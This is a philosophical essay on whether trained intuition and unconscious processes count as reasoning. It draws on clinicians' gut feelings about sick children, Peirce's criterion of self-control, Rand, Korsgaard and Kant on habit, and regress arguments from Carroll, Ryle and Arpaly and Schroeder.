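# Does Intuition Belong Within Reason? Conscious and Unconscious Processes in Rational Decision-Making

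## What exactly is in dispute?

Reason is the capacity to form beliefs and choose actions in light of considerations for or against them. A person who compares two job offers and takes the one with the shorter commute is clearly using it. Philosophers disagree about how much further reason extends, and they tend to test their answers on bodily functions that run without thought and on experts who judge or act without deliberating.

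When a woman starts up a staircase, her heart speeds up without her deciding that it should. Part of the cause seems to be a signal from the brain's movement areas, which physiologists call central command. According to *Determinants of cardiac output in health and heart failure*, a 2025 review, this signal acts before exercise and at its start, so the pulse can rise before the muscles run short of oxygen. The evidence for central command is weaker for gentle effort. *Central and peripheral haemodynamics at exercise onset*, a 2024 study, compared voluntary contractions with electrically stimulated ones and found that heart rate rose in much the same way for the first 40 seconds. However much the central signal and reflexes each contribute, the faster heartbeat is an example of autonomic regulation, the nervous system's largely involuntary control of functions such as heartbeat, digestion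 and pupil size.

A family doctor may examine a feverish two-year-old, find nothing alarming, and still feel that something is badly wrong without being able to say what. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, asked doctors in Flanders to record such feelings at the end of consultations with 3,890 children. Where the clinical picture looked harmless, the feeling was associated with drowsiness, changed breathing, weight loss and a history of convulsions, and very strongly with a parent's worry that this illness was unlike any before it. A sensible doctor would count all of these as evidence. But a doctor can have the feeling without having put them together as evidence, or even having noticed which of them was troubling her.

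Is the quickened pulse an exercise of reason? Is the doctor's worry?

### Reason, reasoning and rationality

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "reason" for a capacity, an activity and a standard. The capacity, defined above, is one that a person keeps while asleep. The activity is reasoning, which McHugh and Way's *What is Reasoning?* treats as a particular way of revising one's attitudes, chiefly beliefs and intentions. For example, someone who means to buy beer and realises that only the shop sells it forms the intention of going there. A bang on the head can also change what someone believes, but that isn't reasoning. The standard is rationality, which a belief, choice or person has when it meets the standards of reason. Philosophers disagree about what those standards demand. Many say that being rational consists in responding correctly to reasons. Broome, in *Reasons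 and rationality*, rejects this view and keeps from it only the requirement that you intend to do what you believe you ought to do, which he counts as one requirement among many.

Someone can easily engage in the activity without meeting the standard. McHugh and Way give the example of a person who knows that if Jane had a beer there are none left, finds that there are none left, and concludes that Jane had a beer. This person has reasoned, but badly, because somebody else may have drunk the beers. A conclusion can also be exactly what a person's evidence supports even though no reasoning led to it.

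So somebody could deny that the doctor was reasoning when the worry struck her and still grant that the worry was rational. McHugh and Way, for example, limit *reasoning* to what is conscious and active, but they do this to define their subject. It does not commit them to calling the doctor's judgement irrational or even second-rate.

### Conscious, voluntary, effortful, statable

Deliberation is conscious, voluntary thinking aimed at settling what to believe or do. An automatic process is a mental or bodily process that runs without any conscious decision to start or steer it. In everyday life, a process can be conscious, voluntary, effortful or statable in words without being all four, so deliberation and automatic processes are not two ends of a single scale.

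Consciousness, intention and effort do not always go together. A tune stuck in the head is conscious but involuntary. The psychologist Gigerenzer points out in *The Intelligence of Intuition* that practised typists intend to type but do not consciously move their fingers. The decision to write a letter is conscious, and the finger movements that carry it out are automatic. Someone who knows that the bakery shuts on Sundays, and remembers that today is Sunday, concludes without effort that it is shut. Trying to recall a name can be hard work, but the name may come to mind an hour later, when one is no longer trying.

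Being able to put something into words is perhaps the hardest of these properties to pin down. Most people can recognise a face without being able to list its features. A native speaker of English hears at once that "I could not agree to you" is wrong, but may have no idea which rule it breaks. A skill can also be put into words later. Baseball outfielders catch high balls using a simple rule (roughly, run so that the angle at which you look up at the ball stays the same) that they need not be aware of. Once researchers had worked the rule out, coaches could teach it to beginners. The reverse can happen with tying shoelaces. A child learns the steps one by one, and an adult who starts to think about them may fumble the knot.

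Philosophers who tie reasoning to consciousness usually don't insist on all four properties. Paul Boghossian says that the reasoning he cares about is "person-level, conscious, and voluntary", where "person-level" means that the person does it and not merely some part of her nervous system. He does not require effort, and McHugh and Way do not require words, spoken or silent. Anyone who argues that intuition falls outside reason therefore has to say which missing property is supposed to exclude it. On these accounts, the doctor's lack of effort and her inability to explain her worry don't count against her, but the fact that it came unbidden, from a process she was not aware of, does.

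That process is distinct from the worry it produced. The worry is conscious, and she can report it, doubt it and act on it, but she cannot observe how it arose. The researchers could only partly reconstruct its origin, since the cues they recorded explained about a third of the variation in when doctors had the feeling. When the heart adjusts to climbing stairs, by contrast, a person may notice neither the regulation nor its result.

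Unconscious processes with conscious results are extremely common. A forum post titled *Intuition* gives the example of simple multiplication. When asked for eight times five, most adults just find themselves with forty. The post concludes that intuition is not a special mode of thought, and that people use the word when they cannot explain a result afterwards. This has some merit as an account of how people talk, but the dispute about reason concerns what convinces someone in the first place. In another of the post's examples, a mathematician feels sure that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later. She will now cite the proof and stop calling it intuition, although the proof isn't what first convinced her.

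### Which intuition?

"Intuition" has at least two other senses that have little to do with the doctor. Philosophers from Descartes onwards have used it for rational insight, the direct grasp of a self-evident truth. That a square cannot have five sides seems true as soon as one understands it, and experience of squares doesn't make it seem truer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) concentrates on seemings of this kind and sets aside the nurse who senses that a baby has a blood infection, or the firefighter who senses where a fire will go. People also use "intuition" for a baseless hunch, like confidence in a lottery number.

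Intuition here means trained intuition, a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning and rests on long practice or experience. Gigerenzer uses a similar definition and draws two conclusions from it. First, practice alone is not enough, because people need feedback to learn from experience. Second, a trained intuition holds only for the domain in which the person trained, so a tennis champion's good intuitions about forehands are no reason to trust her intuitions about investments.

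Trained intuition and mere gut feeling can feel exactly alike to the person who has them. The medical research is also hard to interpret, because doctors use "gut feeling" for what they hope is trained intuition, and they don't always mean the same thing by it. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) note that some researchers mean any sense that something is wrong, while others mean a sense that something is wrong despite a reassuring examination. When Turnbull and colleagues asked clinicians in England whether a child might be more ill than was superficially apparent, the clinicians said yes for 20 per cent of more than 8,000 children. In Flanders, Van den Bruel and colleagues found a figure of about 3 per cent. More experienced clinicians reported the feeling more often in England but less often in Flanders,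 which Van den Bruel and colleagues attribute to the cues having become part of the doctors' conscious assessment. The two teams were probably not measuring the same thing. They also differ on whether the feeling predicts serious illness, but we can settle what an intuition is without settling how accurate it is.

Psychologists often draw the line elsewhere, between fast and slow thinking. Keith Stanovich and Richard West named the two System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman made the contrast famous. System 1 is quick, automatic and nearly effortless, as when someone reads anger in a face. System 2 is slow and deliberate and takes up attention, as when someone multiplies 23 by 17. The contrast is useful, but it groups together several properties that typing, faces and stuck tunes show can occur separately, and Gigerenzer objects that there is little evidence that they cluster at two poles.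 Boghossian's description of the reasoning he studies as "System 1.5 and up" lends some support to this objection. Slow reasoning can also be wrong, though people easily assume it is correct. A post on The Brains Blog, *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, calls this assumption a mistake, and the case of Jane's beer supports the point, since a person can commit that fallacy slowly and carefully.

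### Outside reason, or inside it and failing

"Not rational" can mean either arational or irrational. Something is arational when rational assessment does not apply to it, and irrational when assessment applies and it fails. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, gives the example of singing along to Elton John on the drive to work, which seems neither rational nor irrational. Inference, by contrast, is always one or the other. If I believe that p, and that if p then q, I am rational if I infer q and irrational if I infer something else instead. People usually consider digestion arational, like the weather, because someone whose stomach churns at the wrong moment has made no mistake.

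In *Who is a Reasoner?*, Levy borrows a case from the philosopher Susanna Siegel that bears on whether a judgement produced by a hidden process is arational. You normally eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight, after one, you suddenly find it disgusting. Without knowing it, you are reacting to the salt, the greasy look, the fact that somebody you dislike loves pepperoni, and moral arguments against eating meat that have recently begun to influence you. The aversion seems open to assessment, and more reasonable to the extent that it rests on the moral arguments rather than the grudge. If that is right, it cannot be arational, even though its origins are hidden. But a philosopher who thinks that reasoning must be conscious can accept this assessment and still deny that you *reasoned* your way to the aversion.

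### Three views, and a comparison that runs both ways

On the narrow view, only conscious, controlled thinking is reasoning. The doctor begins to reason when she asks herself what is bothering her, and the pulse on the stairs is not part of her reasoning.

On the broad view, processes outside awareness can be exercises of reason, and trained intuition is the leading example. The doctor's worry can then be an exercise of her reason, although a bodily process such as her heartbeat is not.

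On the broadest view, a reasoning mind regulates even the body's vital functions. The few defenders of this view have argued by analogy with skill, treating the heartbeat as something like a habit so well practised that we no longer think about it.

Levy, who defends a version of the broad view, tries to avoid a merely verbal dispute by arguing that reasoning is a natural psychological kind, so a definition can get its boundaries wrong. In one experiment that Levy cites, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head. They copied her method if her hands had been free, but not if her hands had been occupied. Psychologists describe such infants as reasoning that she must have had some need to use her head, yet the infants can hardly have gone through those steps consciously. Defining reasoning as conscious would obscure whatever they share with an adult who does.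 Levy allows that conscious reasoning might be a kind of its own, nested inside the larger one. In that case the disagreement is about which grouping explains more, which is a real question, though less dramatic than whether intuition is "rational".

The trickiest part of the dispute is that both sides can use the same comparison. A concert pianist absorbed in playing does not deliberate about her finger movements, and nobody deliberates about their heartbeat. Suppose the two cases are alike in every respect that matters. Someone who is certain that a heartbeat has nothing to do with reason will conclude that the pianist's playing doesn't either, at least while she is not thinking about it. Someone who is certain that she plays intelligently, using reason throughout, will conclude that reason must also be at work in the heart. The comparison shows only that both belong to reason or neither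 does, so the conclusion a person draws depends on which verdict they were surer of beforehand.

Anyone who holds the broad view must find a difference between the pianist's playing and a heartbeat. She does not consciously steer her fingers, so the difference must lie elsewhere. Practice is an obvious candidate, because she learned the piece by attending to the order and timing of each finger, while nobody remembers learning to make their heart beat. But this will not persuade anyone who already thinks of the heartbeat as an old habit, since people forget how they learned many things.

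## Why hold that reason must be conscious and controlled?

A defender of the narrow view can accept that unconscious processes are intelligent and reliable, but holds that they lack something reasoning has. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce probably gave the clearest account of the difference, which is that a person can find fault with her own reasoning and change it. If he is right, the doctor's hidden process and her heartbeat both fall outside reason, even if the hidden process is far more sophisticated.

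### Criticism and control

Peirce set out the argument in his 1903 Harvard lectures, in a passage headed *Normative Judgments*. In his view, someone who concludes that the bakery is shut because it is Sunday assumes that the same step would be justified in any similar case. She therefore has at least a vague idea of a class of good inferences, and her own inference either belongs to that class or doesn't. So reasoning can always be criticized as good or bad.

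But Peirce thinks it makes sense to criticise only what a person can control. Calling an inference bad implies that the person shouldn't have drawn it, which is pointless if she couldn't have done anything about it. Calling an uncontrollable operation of thought sound or unsound is, he says, as ridiculous as pronouncing "the growth of your hair to be morally good or bad". You can say the words, but you can't really make the judgement once you think clearly about what it means.

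His remaining premise is that people cannot control the unconscious operations of their minds. He admits that some of these are "logically exactly analogous to inferences". An unconscious process might lead a doctor from the same evidence to the same conclusion as a careful argument would. But on his view, since she can't control the process, nobody can criticise it, and so it isn't reasoning.

Control here requires a person to give up a conclusion in the very act of finding fault with it, not some time afterwards. Peirce's undated manuscript *Reasoning and Instinct* contains an example of a conclusion that fails this test. You lay a small grey square on a sheet of red paper and cover both with thin muslin. You then put a second square, cut from the same grey paper and with its own little piece of muslin, on top. A friend will tell you that the first square is green and the second is grey.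 You know that they match, and you still see green, though less strongly than your friend does. By contrast, a person who sees the mistake in the fallacy about Jane's beer no longer draws the conclusion.

Someone who holds that reason must be conscious and controlled can still value unconscious processes. Stjernfelt (2021), in *Conscious Self-Control as Criterion for Reasoning*, quotes an 1893 text in which Peirce remarks that breathing, circulation and digestion go better when conscious reasoning doesn't interfere. Peirce thought the same of the many small inferences people make every day, which too much logical scrutiny would only spoil. He reserved conscious criticism for our "grander purposes", where people can't rely on routine.

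In *Reasoning and Instinct*, Peirce argues that a process can reach correct conclusions without being reasoning. He discusses the logical machines that William Stanley Jevons and Allan Marquand built in the nineteenth century. Someone set up premises on the face of Marquand's machine: a board consists of bondholders and shareholders, no member is both, and all the bondholders are members. A turn of the crank produced the correct conclusion that no shareholder is a bondholder. Peirce still denies that the machine reasons, because if its design had a flaw, it would go on producing wrong conclusions just as smoothly. He says the same of a person who applies a rule of arithmetic that she has never understood. If the rule does not fit the case, she goes hopelessly wrong. People who reason approve of their method but are ready to re-examine it, and this readiness gives them some assurance that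 they will find their mistakes.

This seems to be the best thing about the narrow view, and it applies to the doctor. Suppose she trained on a ward where most drowsy children had meningitis, and now works in a village where most drowsy children have just slept badly. She will feel the same alarm as before. If she asks herself where the feeling comes from, she may discover that it is no longer a reliable sign of meningitis.

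### Thinking as a choice

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand argued for a similar conclusion in a speech from her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, excerpted by the Ayn Rand Institute. The hero says that the stomach, lungs and heart work automatically but the mind does not. Descartes had already described the body as a machine that runs without thought, but Rand was more interested in what follows about responsibility. On her account, the brain automatically turns sensations into perceptions, in animals as in people, but a person has to start and sustain the work of forming concepts and drawing conclusions. "Volition begins with the first syllogism," she writes. This effort can fail, so people also have to discover the rules of logic and correct their own errors. Because each person chooses whether to make the effort or drift, Rand holds each person responsible for the result.

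The distinction between the mind and the heart rests on choice, not fallibility, since hearts go wrong too. A juror who nods along without weighing the evidence has neglected to do something, whereas a person whose heart skips a beat has not neglected anything at that moment. That seems right about the juror, but it is much less obvious that everything the mind does is a matter of choice. The answer to eight times five comes to most adults whether or not they choose to think, and someone who holds the broad view will say that much of the mind's work happens this way.

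Rand answers that such knowledge was once the product of deliberate thought and has since become "automatized". In passages collected in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Subconscious*, she describes how a child learns to walk through many faltering attempts. Once it has learned, it need only decide to walk, without thinking about balance or the length of each step. Likewise, an adult sees a table as a piece of furniture, although the eye takes in only an object with four legs, because the adult learned the rest bit by bit. In general, a person first learns something with focused attention, and the connections then become automatic, which frees the mind to learn something harder. Rand compares the subconscious to a computer programmed by conscious thinking or by chance. Its output includes the emotions, which she calls "lightning-like estimates of the things around you".

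This brings Rand close to the broad view. If the doctor spent years attending to sick children, her sudden worry could come from knowledge she acquired by reasoning. Rand would then have no ground for treating the worry as alien to reason, as she might treat a craving or a superstition.

They would still disagree about what the doctor may do with her feeling. Rand held that emotions are not tools of cognition. In a 1964 interview, which the Ayn Rand Institute also excerpts, she said that a rational man never acts on an emotion he cannot account for. He finds the premises behind it and corrects them if they are wrong. So the doctor who can't say what troubles her about a two-year-old would have to find out before sending the child to hospital, which is a severe requirement when she has ten minutes to decide. Her feeling might usefully prompt her to look again, but it could not by itself settle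 what to do.

Critics have also attacked the idea that everything in the subconscious started out as conscious learning. In a *Book Review* (2008) on the blog Ayn Rand Contra Human Nature, Greg Nyquist uses the psychologist Guy Claxton's *Hare Brain, Tortoise Mind* against Rand. Claxton holds that people pick up subtle regularities from experience without putting them into words, and that deliberate thinking can interfere with this. Nyquist mainly attacks the sentence "There is nothing in the subconscious besides what you acquired by conscious means", which, as a commenter on the review pointed out, comes from Rand's follower Leonard Peikoff. The commenter added that Rand herself allowed that the subconscious could be programmed by chance. Nyquist replied that Peikoff had said the sentence in a lecture with Rand present.

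A native speaker can hear that "I could not agree to you" is wrong without ever having studied the rule. This is a problem for the view that the subconscious only stores the results of conscious thinking. A defender of Rand can reply that the speaker consciously heard thousands of English sentences and that her subconscious merely integrated them, as Peikoff allows. But the rule came from that integration, which was not conscious. If the rule is part of what she knows, a process she never directed did more than store the results of her thinking. Nyquist seems to have the better argument here, though it doesn't affect Rand's stricter claim that nobody should act on an unexamined feeling.

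### Stepping back from an impulse

Christine Korsgaard offers a more careful counterpart to Rand's demand that people examine their feelings. In *The Sources of Normativity*, her contribution to The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, she argues that the need for reasons comes from the structure of human minds. Of an animal she writes, "Its perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will." People, however, can attend to their own perceptions and desires, and when they do, they have to ask whether an impulse to believe or to act is really a reason. For Korsgaard, an impulse that withstands this scrutiny is a reason, so the word "reason" refers to "a kind of reflective success".

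One of her examples shows how an unbidden feeling can fail. A lawyer finds that a client who left his money to medical research later made a second will, in favour of a worthless nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could quietly destroy the second will, but the thought fills her with disapproval. Now, this lawyer has read Hume, and she believes that people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts generally undermine the system of justice. This one, which nobody will ever discover, would do no such harm. Knowing where her disapproval comes from, she can no longer see it as a reason. (Korsgaard doesn't think she should stop there. The lawyer is now drawn to whatever is useful, and she can ask whether *that* is a reason, so a regress threatens.)

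Like the lawyer, the doctor can notice her worry and ask whether it is a reason to send the child to hospital. On Korsgaard's account, it seems, having the worry is not enough to make it a reason.

It is harder to say whether the scrutiny has to take place. Korsgaard says that a person has reasons if her impulses withstand scrutiny, so a person could have reasons that nobody has yet scrutinised. The doctor's worry might be one, because it would survive if she examined it. But Korsgaard also says, following Kant, that a reflective mind must endorse a desire before it can act on it. Taken literally, that would make much ordinary action impossible or at least less than fully human, since nobody stops to endorse the desire to scratch her nose. The weaker reading, which makes *openness* to reflection the mark of reason, is more plausible. It gives less support to the narrow view, because a trained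 intuition can be open to reflection even if the process behind it is not.

Even on that reading, reflection distinguishes the worry from the pulse. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, his commentary on Korsgaard, Thomas Nagel points out that not everything we notice about ourselves requires a decision. We can't decide whether to be mortal, though we may have to decide how to feel about it. We do have to decide about our beliefs, acts and intentions. A doctor who notices her worry has to decide whether to believe it, whereas a woman who notices her heart pounding on the stairs can decide to slow down but has no decision to make about the pounding itself.

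Korsgaard's model is Kant, who disliked habit because he thought it reduces the mind's freedom. Vujošević (2020), in *Kant's Conception of Moral Strength*, discusses Kant's claim that virtue can never become a habit. For Kant, a virtuous person must freely adopt her maxims, the principles on which she acts, in each new situation. If helping people became a habit, she would lose the freedom that distinguishes an act done from duty. Her help might be just as useful, but it would come from repetition rather than from her judgement that she ought to help.

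Kant did not condemn every practised skill, however. Valpione's *The Vital Habit in Kant's Philosophy* sets out the kinds of habit that Kant distinguished. One is mere readiness, such as an athlete gains in training, which Kant describes as "I can, if I want to." At the other extreme is an inner compulsion to keep behaving as before, like that of a lawyer who can't speak in public without fingering a piece of string. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant says that virtue could be a habit after all, provided it is one "determining itself in its action by the idea of the law".

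Kant, then, objects to a habit that has become a necessity and operates whatever the person now thinks. A trained intuition needn't be like that. The doctor can't help feeling worried, but she can still decline to act on the feeling. A doctor who sent every drowsy child to hospital out of habit, and could no longer do otherwise, would be like the lawyer with his string. Kant is also writing about the moral worth of actions, and it takes a further argument to show that a *judgement* stops being rational when it becomes habitual. Peirce tried to supply one by treating thinking as a kind of conduct. In notes for his *Adirondack Summer School Lectures* (1905), he wrote that logic is an application of ethics to thought.

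### Habits that answer to criticism

Much therefore depends on Peirce's argument, and the premise that looks easiest to attack is that people can't control what is unconscious. His own examples are evidence against it. If you cross two fingers and roll a marble between them, you will feel two marbles, but Peirce reports that the illusion disappears after a little practice. Most people can't see that outdoor shadows are bluish because they unconsciously allow for the light, but painters generally learn to see it. However, Peirce had never heard of anyone who trained an ear to pick out the single vibrations in a musical note. So people can learn to control some unconscious processes but not others.

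People can also train their own habits on purpose, and Peirce in effect wrote instructions for doing so. As Stjernfelt recounts, a person reviews what she did, compares it with her ideal, works out where she went wrong, and then rehearses something better in her imagination until it becomes a habit. The doctor could do this by reviewing, once a month, the cases that alarmed her. She finds that she worries too much about quiet children, and pays attention to what else was true of the ones who turned out to be ill. A year later, quiet children alarm her only if something else is wrong. The process behind her alarm is still hidden from her, but her criticism has changed it.

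A defender of the narrow view can reply that controlling how a process is trained isn't the same as controlling the process. A gardener is responsible for the state of the garden, but she doesn't do the growing. Similarly, the doctor reasons when she reviews her old cases and when she decides what to make of today's alarm. On this view, the alarm itself comes from a mechanism she has adjusted, not from her reasoning.

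That argument is less convincing if, as Peirce held, people have no control even over a *conscious* inference while they are making it. In *Lowell Lecture I* (1903), he says that the act is irresistible at the instant, and that self-criticism comes immediately afterwards, when the reasoner compares what she has done with a norm. If I know that the shop shuts on Sundays and that today is Sunday, I don't choose whether the conclusion strikes me. A person therefore corrects both conscious inferences and trained habits after the event, the former within a second and the latter over a year. It would be odd if that difference in timing decided which of them belongs to reason.

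The better reply returns to the demand that a faulty conclusion should disappear as soon as we find fault with it. When the doctor decides that her alarm is baseless, the feeling may well persist, just as the green square stays green. Her judgement that the child is seriously ill doesn't have to persist, and if she is sensible it won't. By Peirce's test, the judgement belongs to reason and the feeling doesn't. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it means that reason includes much of what people ordinarily call intuition, namely the judgements they make on the strength of such feelings.

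According to Stjernfelt, Peirce also didn't require the check to take place, only that the person could appeal to one. He compared this with lawful behaviour, which doesn't require a trial, only confidence that a court would take one's side. By this standard, a mathematician who skips three lines of a proof is still reasoning, because she could write them out on request. It is less clear that the doctor is. She is confident, but if challenged she could only say that the child looks wrong to her.

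### Faulting a result and faulting a person

Peirce's hair comparison assumes that we can criticise only what we can control, but we can criticise things without implying that anyone controlled them. If "forty-two" had popped into someone's head in answer to eight times five, it would have been wrong, although she had no more control over it than over "forty". We can also call someone's hair thin or healthy without blaming him for it. We can't call its growth *morally* good or bad, though, and the comparison depends on that word. Peirce moves from moral to logical criticism because he regards logical goodness as a special case of moral goodness. The comparison gives readers who don't share this view no reason to think that "unsound" must carry blame.

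A defender of Peirce can reply that his critic sets too low a standard for assessment. A thermometer can be wrong, and a heart can beat too fast for the effort its owner is making. If being able to go wrong were enough for reason, a thermometer would have reason. Calling reasoning "unsound" must therefore mean more than that its result was incorrect. For Peirce, it means criticizing a person for taking a step she ought not to have taken.

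We can also judge the basis of a belief, which is different from judging whether the belief is true or whether the person is to blame for it. A manager might, without knowing it, mark job applicants down for their accents, and sincerely believe that the last candidate was weak. Even if she was weak, his belief rests on a bad basis. We can say this without deciding whether he is to blame or knowing whether he could have noticed. We can't say it about a thermometer, which has no grounds for its reading. The sudden aversion to pepperoni in Levy's example can also have a better or worse basis, whether or not the person could have done anything about it.

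The defender's last reply is that we fault the manager's belief only because we assume he could discover his prejudice and correct it. On this view, if a brain injury had made the prejudice permanent, we would pity him and stop calling him irrational. People do become slower to blame in such cases, but they would presumably still say that his opinion of the candidate was badly founded, and they would be right not to base a hiring decision on it. The premise that we can fault only what a person could correct looks like the weakest in Peirce's argument, and anyone who doubts that logic is a branch of morals can reject it.

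### Control that nobody notices

Peirce infers directly from a process being unconscious that it is uncontrollable, which is questionable even if we set aside the control people gain through training or practice. A good typist often hits the backspace key before she notices her mistake, and a speaker about to use the wrong name may switch to the right one without pausing. In both cases, something detects and corrects the error without the person consciously doing so.

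In 1905 Peirce listed several grades of control, and Stjernfelt counts seven. The lowest are inhibitions and coordinations that entirely escape consciousness. Above them come instinctive self-control, the control that other people train into us, and the control that we train into ourselves. At the highest grades, a person improves the rule by which she trains herself, then judges the rule by a moral principle and the principle by an ideal of what is fine. Peirce thought that humans surpass other animals mainly because they have more of these grades. If this is right, a process can be unconscious and still be controlled, though perhaps only at a low grade.

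Peirce goes further in *Reasoning and Instinct*, where he writes that we should expect to find every grade of control in our actions, from utter blindness almost to the highest rationality. His example is the palm-swifts of Jamaica, which in 1857 suddenly gave up living in palms after one of their favourite trees had blown down, and took over some swallows' nests on a public building. He finds an element of self-criticism, "and therefore of reasoning", in cases like this, but he doesn't say that the swifts were conscious of criticising themselves. He also says that if a machine could do everything the mind does in reasoning, it would waste a useful word to deny that the machine reasons merely because it isn't conscious. The machines that existed when he wrote lacked the ability to correct their own defects.

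The narrow view requires reason to be both conscious and controlled, but Peirce's argument directly supports only the requirement of control. It supports the requirement of consciousness only through his 1903 assumption that control is impossible without consciousness. If an unconscious process can correct itself, or if feedback from false alarms can adjust the doctor's sense of danger without her ever reviewing a case, the argument gives no reason to exclude that process from reason.

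Defenders of the narrow view can reply that the nervous system also controls a person's pulse as she climbs stairs. If unconscious control were enough for reason, regulating the pulse would count as reasoning, which hardly anyone on either side accepts. The control therefore has to be the person's own. Peirce makes the same point in another text that Stjernfelt quotes, where he explains "self-controlled" as "controlled by the thinker's self". The obvious way for a correction to be the person's own is for her to know she is making it.

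A process may count as something a person does even if she doesn't consciously control it. A typist who backspaces without noticing is correcting the letter to fit the word she means to write, and if she changes her mind about the word, her corrections will change too. Her pulse doesn't seem to depend on her judgment in this way, since it would rise on the stairs whether or not she thought it should.

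## Could every step of reasoning be conscious?

The example of the typist who fixes a word without noticing suggests that a process can be a person's own even though she does not consciously control it. Several philosophers have made the stronger claim that nobody could reason at all without taking some steps they had not first decided to take. If every rational step needed an earlier conscious step to authorise it, that earlier step would need one too, and nobody could ever start reasoning. This regress argument is the main argument against the narrow view.

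### The Tortoise's notebook

The best-known version is a comic dialogue by the author of the *Alice* books. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which the journal *Mind* published in 1895, has Achilles catch up with the Tortoise and sit down on its back. The Tortoise then picks out a short argument from Euclid's geometry, which Achilles writes in his notebook:

- A: Things that equal the same thing equal each other.
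- B: These two sides of the triangle equal the same thing.
- Z: These two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided he writes this down as premise C. It then points out that someone could accept all three premises and still doubt that Z follows. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then he needs E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles's notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise reckons that there are several million steps to come.

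Carroll offers no solution. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to the dialogue in his lifetime, although another of his logical puzzles had drawn immediate responses a year earlier.

The usual lesson is that inferring is something a person does with the premises she accepts. C is true, but writing it down only gives the Tortoise another premise to accept, when it needs to draw the conclusion. A reasoner may still believe that inferences of this kind are valid. Silverstein points out in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* that the regress starts only when the Tortoise treats the rule as a premise. Belief in the rule might instead be a background condition of being able to apply it.

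The Tortoise would be just as stuck if it held C, D and E unconsciously, so the puzzle does not depend on the premises being conscious.

### Stupid thinking

Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, replaces the Tortoise with a dull pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil recites this but still can't see the connection. "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason," Ryle writes. The pupil lacks an ability that he can't gain by learning more facts.

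Ryle mainly opposed the doctrine that people act intelligently only when they first think about some truth or rule that guides them. He objected that thinking can itself be clever or stupid. If an act were intelligent only because of earlier intelligent thinking, that thinking would need still earlier intelligent thinking behind it, and no intelligent act could begin. He compared this with a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody can get a loan. A poor chess player might memorise every maxim that a strong player can teach him, but he would still have to recall the right one at the right moment and see how it applied, and he could do either badly.

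People can also think of a rule without acting on it. Ryle often persuaded himself to smoke less while he was lighting his pipe. If some go-between in the mind has to turn the rule into action, it must both understand rules and move the body, so we would still have to explain how its understanding leads to movement.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the argument with an instruction manual. To follow the manual, I need to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill consisted in following instructions, I would need a second set of instructions for applying the first. Hertzberg concludes only that people can exercise some skills without such guidance. Ryle goes further, saying that explicit reasoning is just one kind of rational behaviour. He points out that seeing a joke takes intelligence, though nobody argues himself into seeing one.

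One way to stop Ryle's regress is to deny that calling up the relevant knowledge is itself intelligent or stupid. Jason Stanley, who thinks that knowledge of facts guides skilled action, says that this step happens automatically and can only go well or badly. In reply, Weatherson's *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) gives the example of Suzy, whose friend asks whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill has invited Jack, and parties that Jack attends rarely go well. After a minute's thought, Suzy recalls that Jack is out of town, so she says yes. It was smart of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to start ruling out an alien invasion. Stanley could credit Suzy's minute of deliberate thought, but she did not decide that Jack would come to mind and aliens wouldn't. Weatherson also borrows an example from Angela Smith: people blame someone who forgets a friend's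 birthday, though hardly anyone forgets on purpose. This also counts against Peirce, who held that we can criticise only what a person controls.

### Deliberating about whether to deliberate

In 2012 the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder gave the argument a form that concerns acting for reasons. It runs roughly like this:

1. Deliberation is something people do voluntarily.
2. Whatever people do voluntarily, they do for reasons.
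3. Suppose that nobody can do anything for a reason without first deliberating about it.
4. Then anyone who deliberates must already have deliberated about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do *that*, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can get through an endless series of deliberations, yet people do deliberate. So the supposition in step 3 is false.
6. It does not help to put some other voluntary act in place of the earlier deliberation, because people would have to do that for reasons too.
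7. So there must be processes, neither deliberative nor voluntary, that enable people to think and act for reasons.

The blog Atheist Ethicist summarises the pair's case for step 1, which is that people can choose whether to deliberate, alcohol impairs their deliberation, and a boss can order an employee to deliberate. The alcohol example is weak evidence, because alcohol also slows the reflexes. The boss's order is better evidence. She can tell an employee to weigh up a new promotion scheme, which he can do voluntarily, but she can't sensibly order him to find it convincing. Being convinced isn't voluntary, which suggests where the processes in step 7 might be.

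One could defend the link between acting for reasons and deliberation by saying that the deliberation can happen earlier. A commuter who worked out the best route years ago now takes it without thinking, and his reasons seem to come from that earlier deliberation. Rand's account of automatized knowledge has the same structure. But the earlier deliberation was itself a voluntary activity done for reasons, so on this view it needs a still earlier one. Eventually we reach a first deliberation, in childhood. If the child deliberated for reasons, people can do things for reasons without prior deliberation. If she didn't, it's hard to see how her deliberation could give later acts reasons that it lacked, which is Ryle's point about the loan again.

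Or perhaps a person acts for a reason if she would have decided on the same act had she deliberated, even if she never did. Arpaly and Schroeder think that this leads to trouble too, because the imaginary deliberation would also have to be for reasons, and so would need another imaginary one behind it. This regress looks less damaging than one of actual deliberations, since merely possible events take up no time. A bigger difficulty is that a deliberation that never took place can't explain what a person did. A man might grab whatever is by the door as he leaves, which today is an umbrella. He would have taken it if he had thought about the rain, but the rain isn't his reason for taking it. Peirce's readiness to appeal to a check may still be a good sign that someone is reasoning, but it can't be what moved that person.

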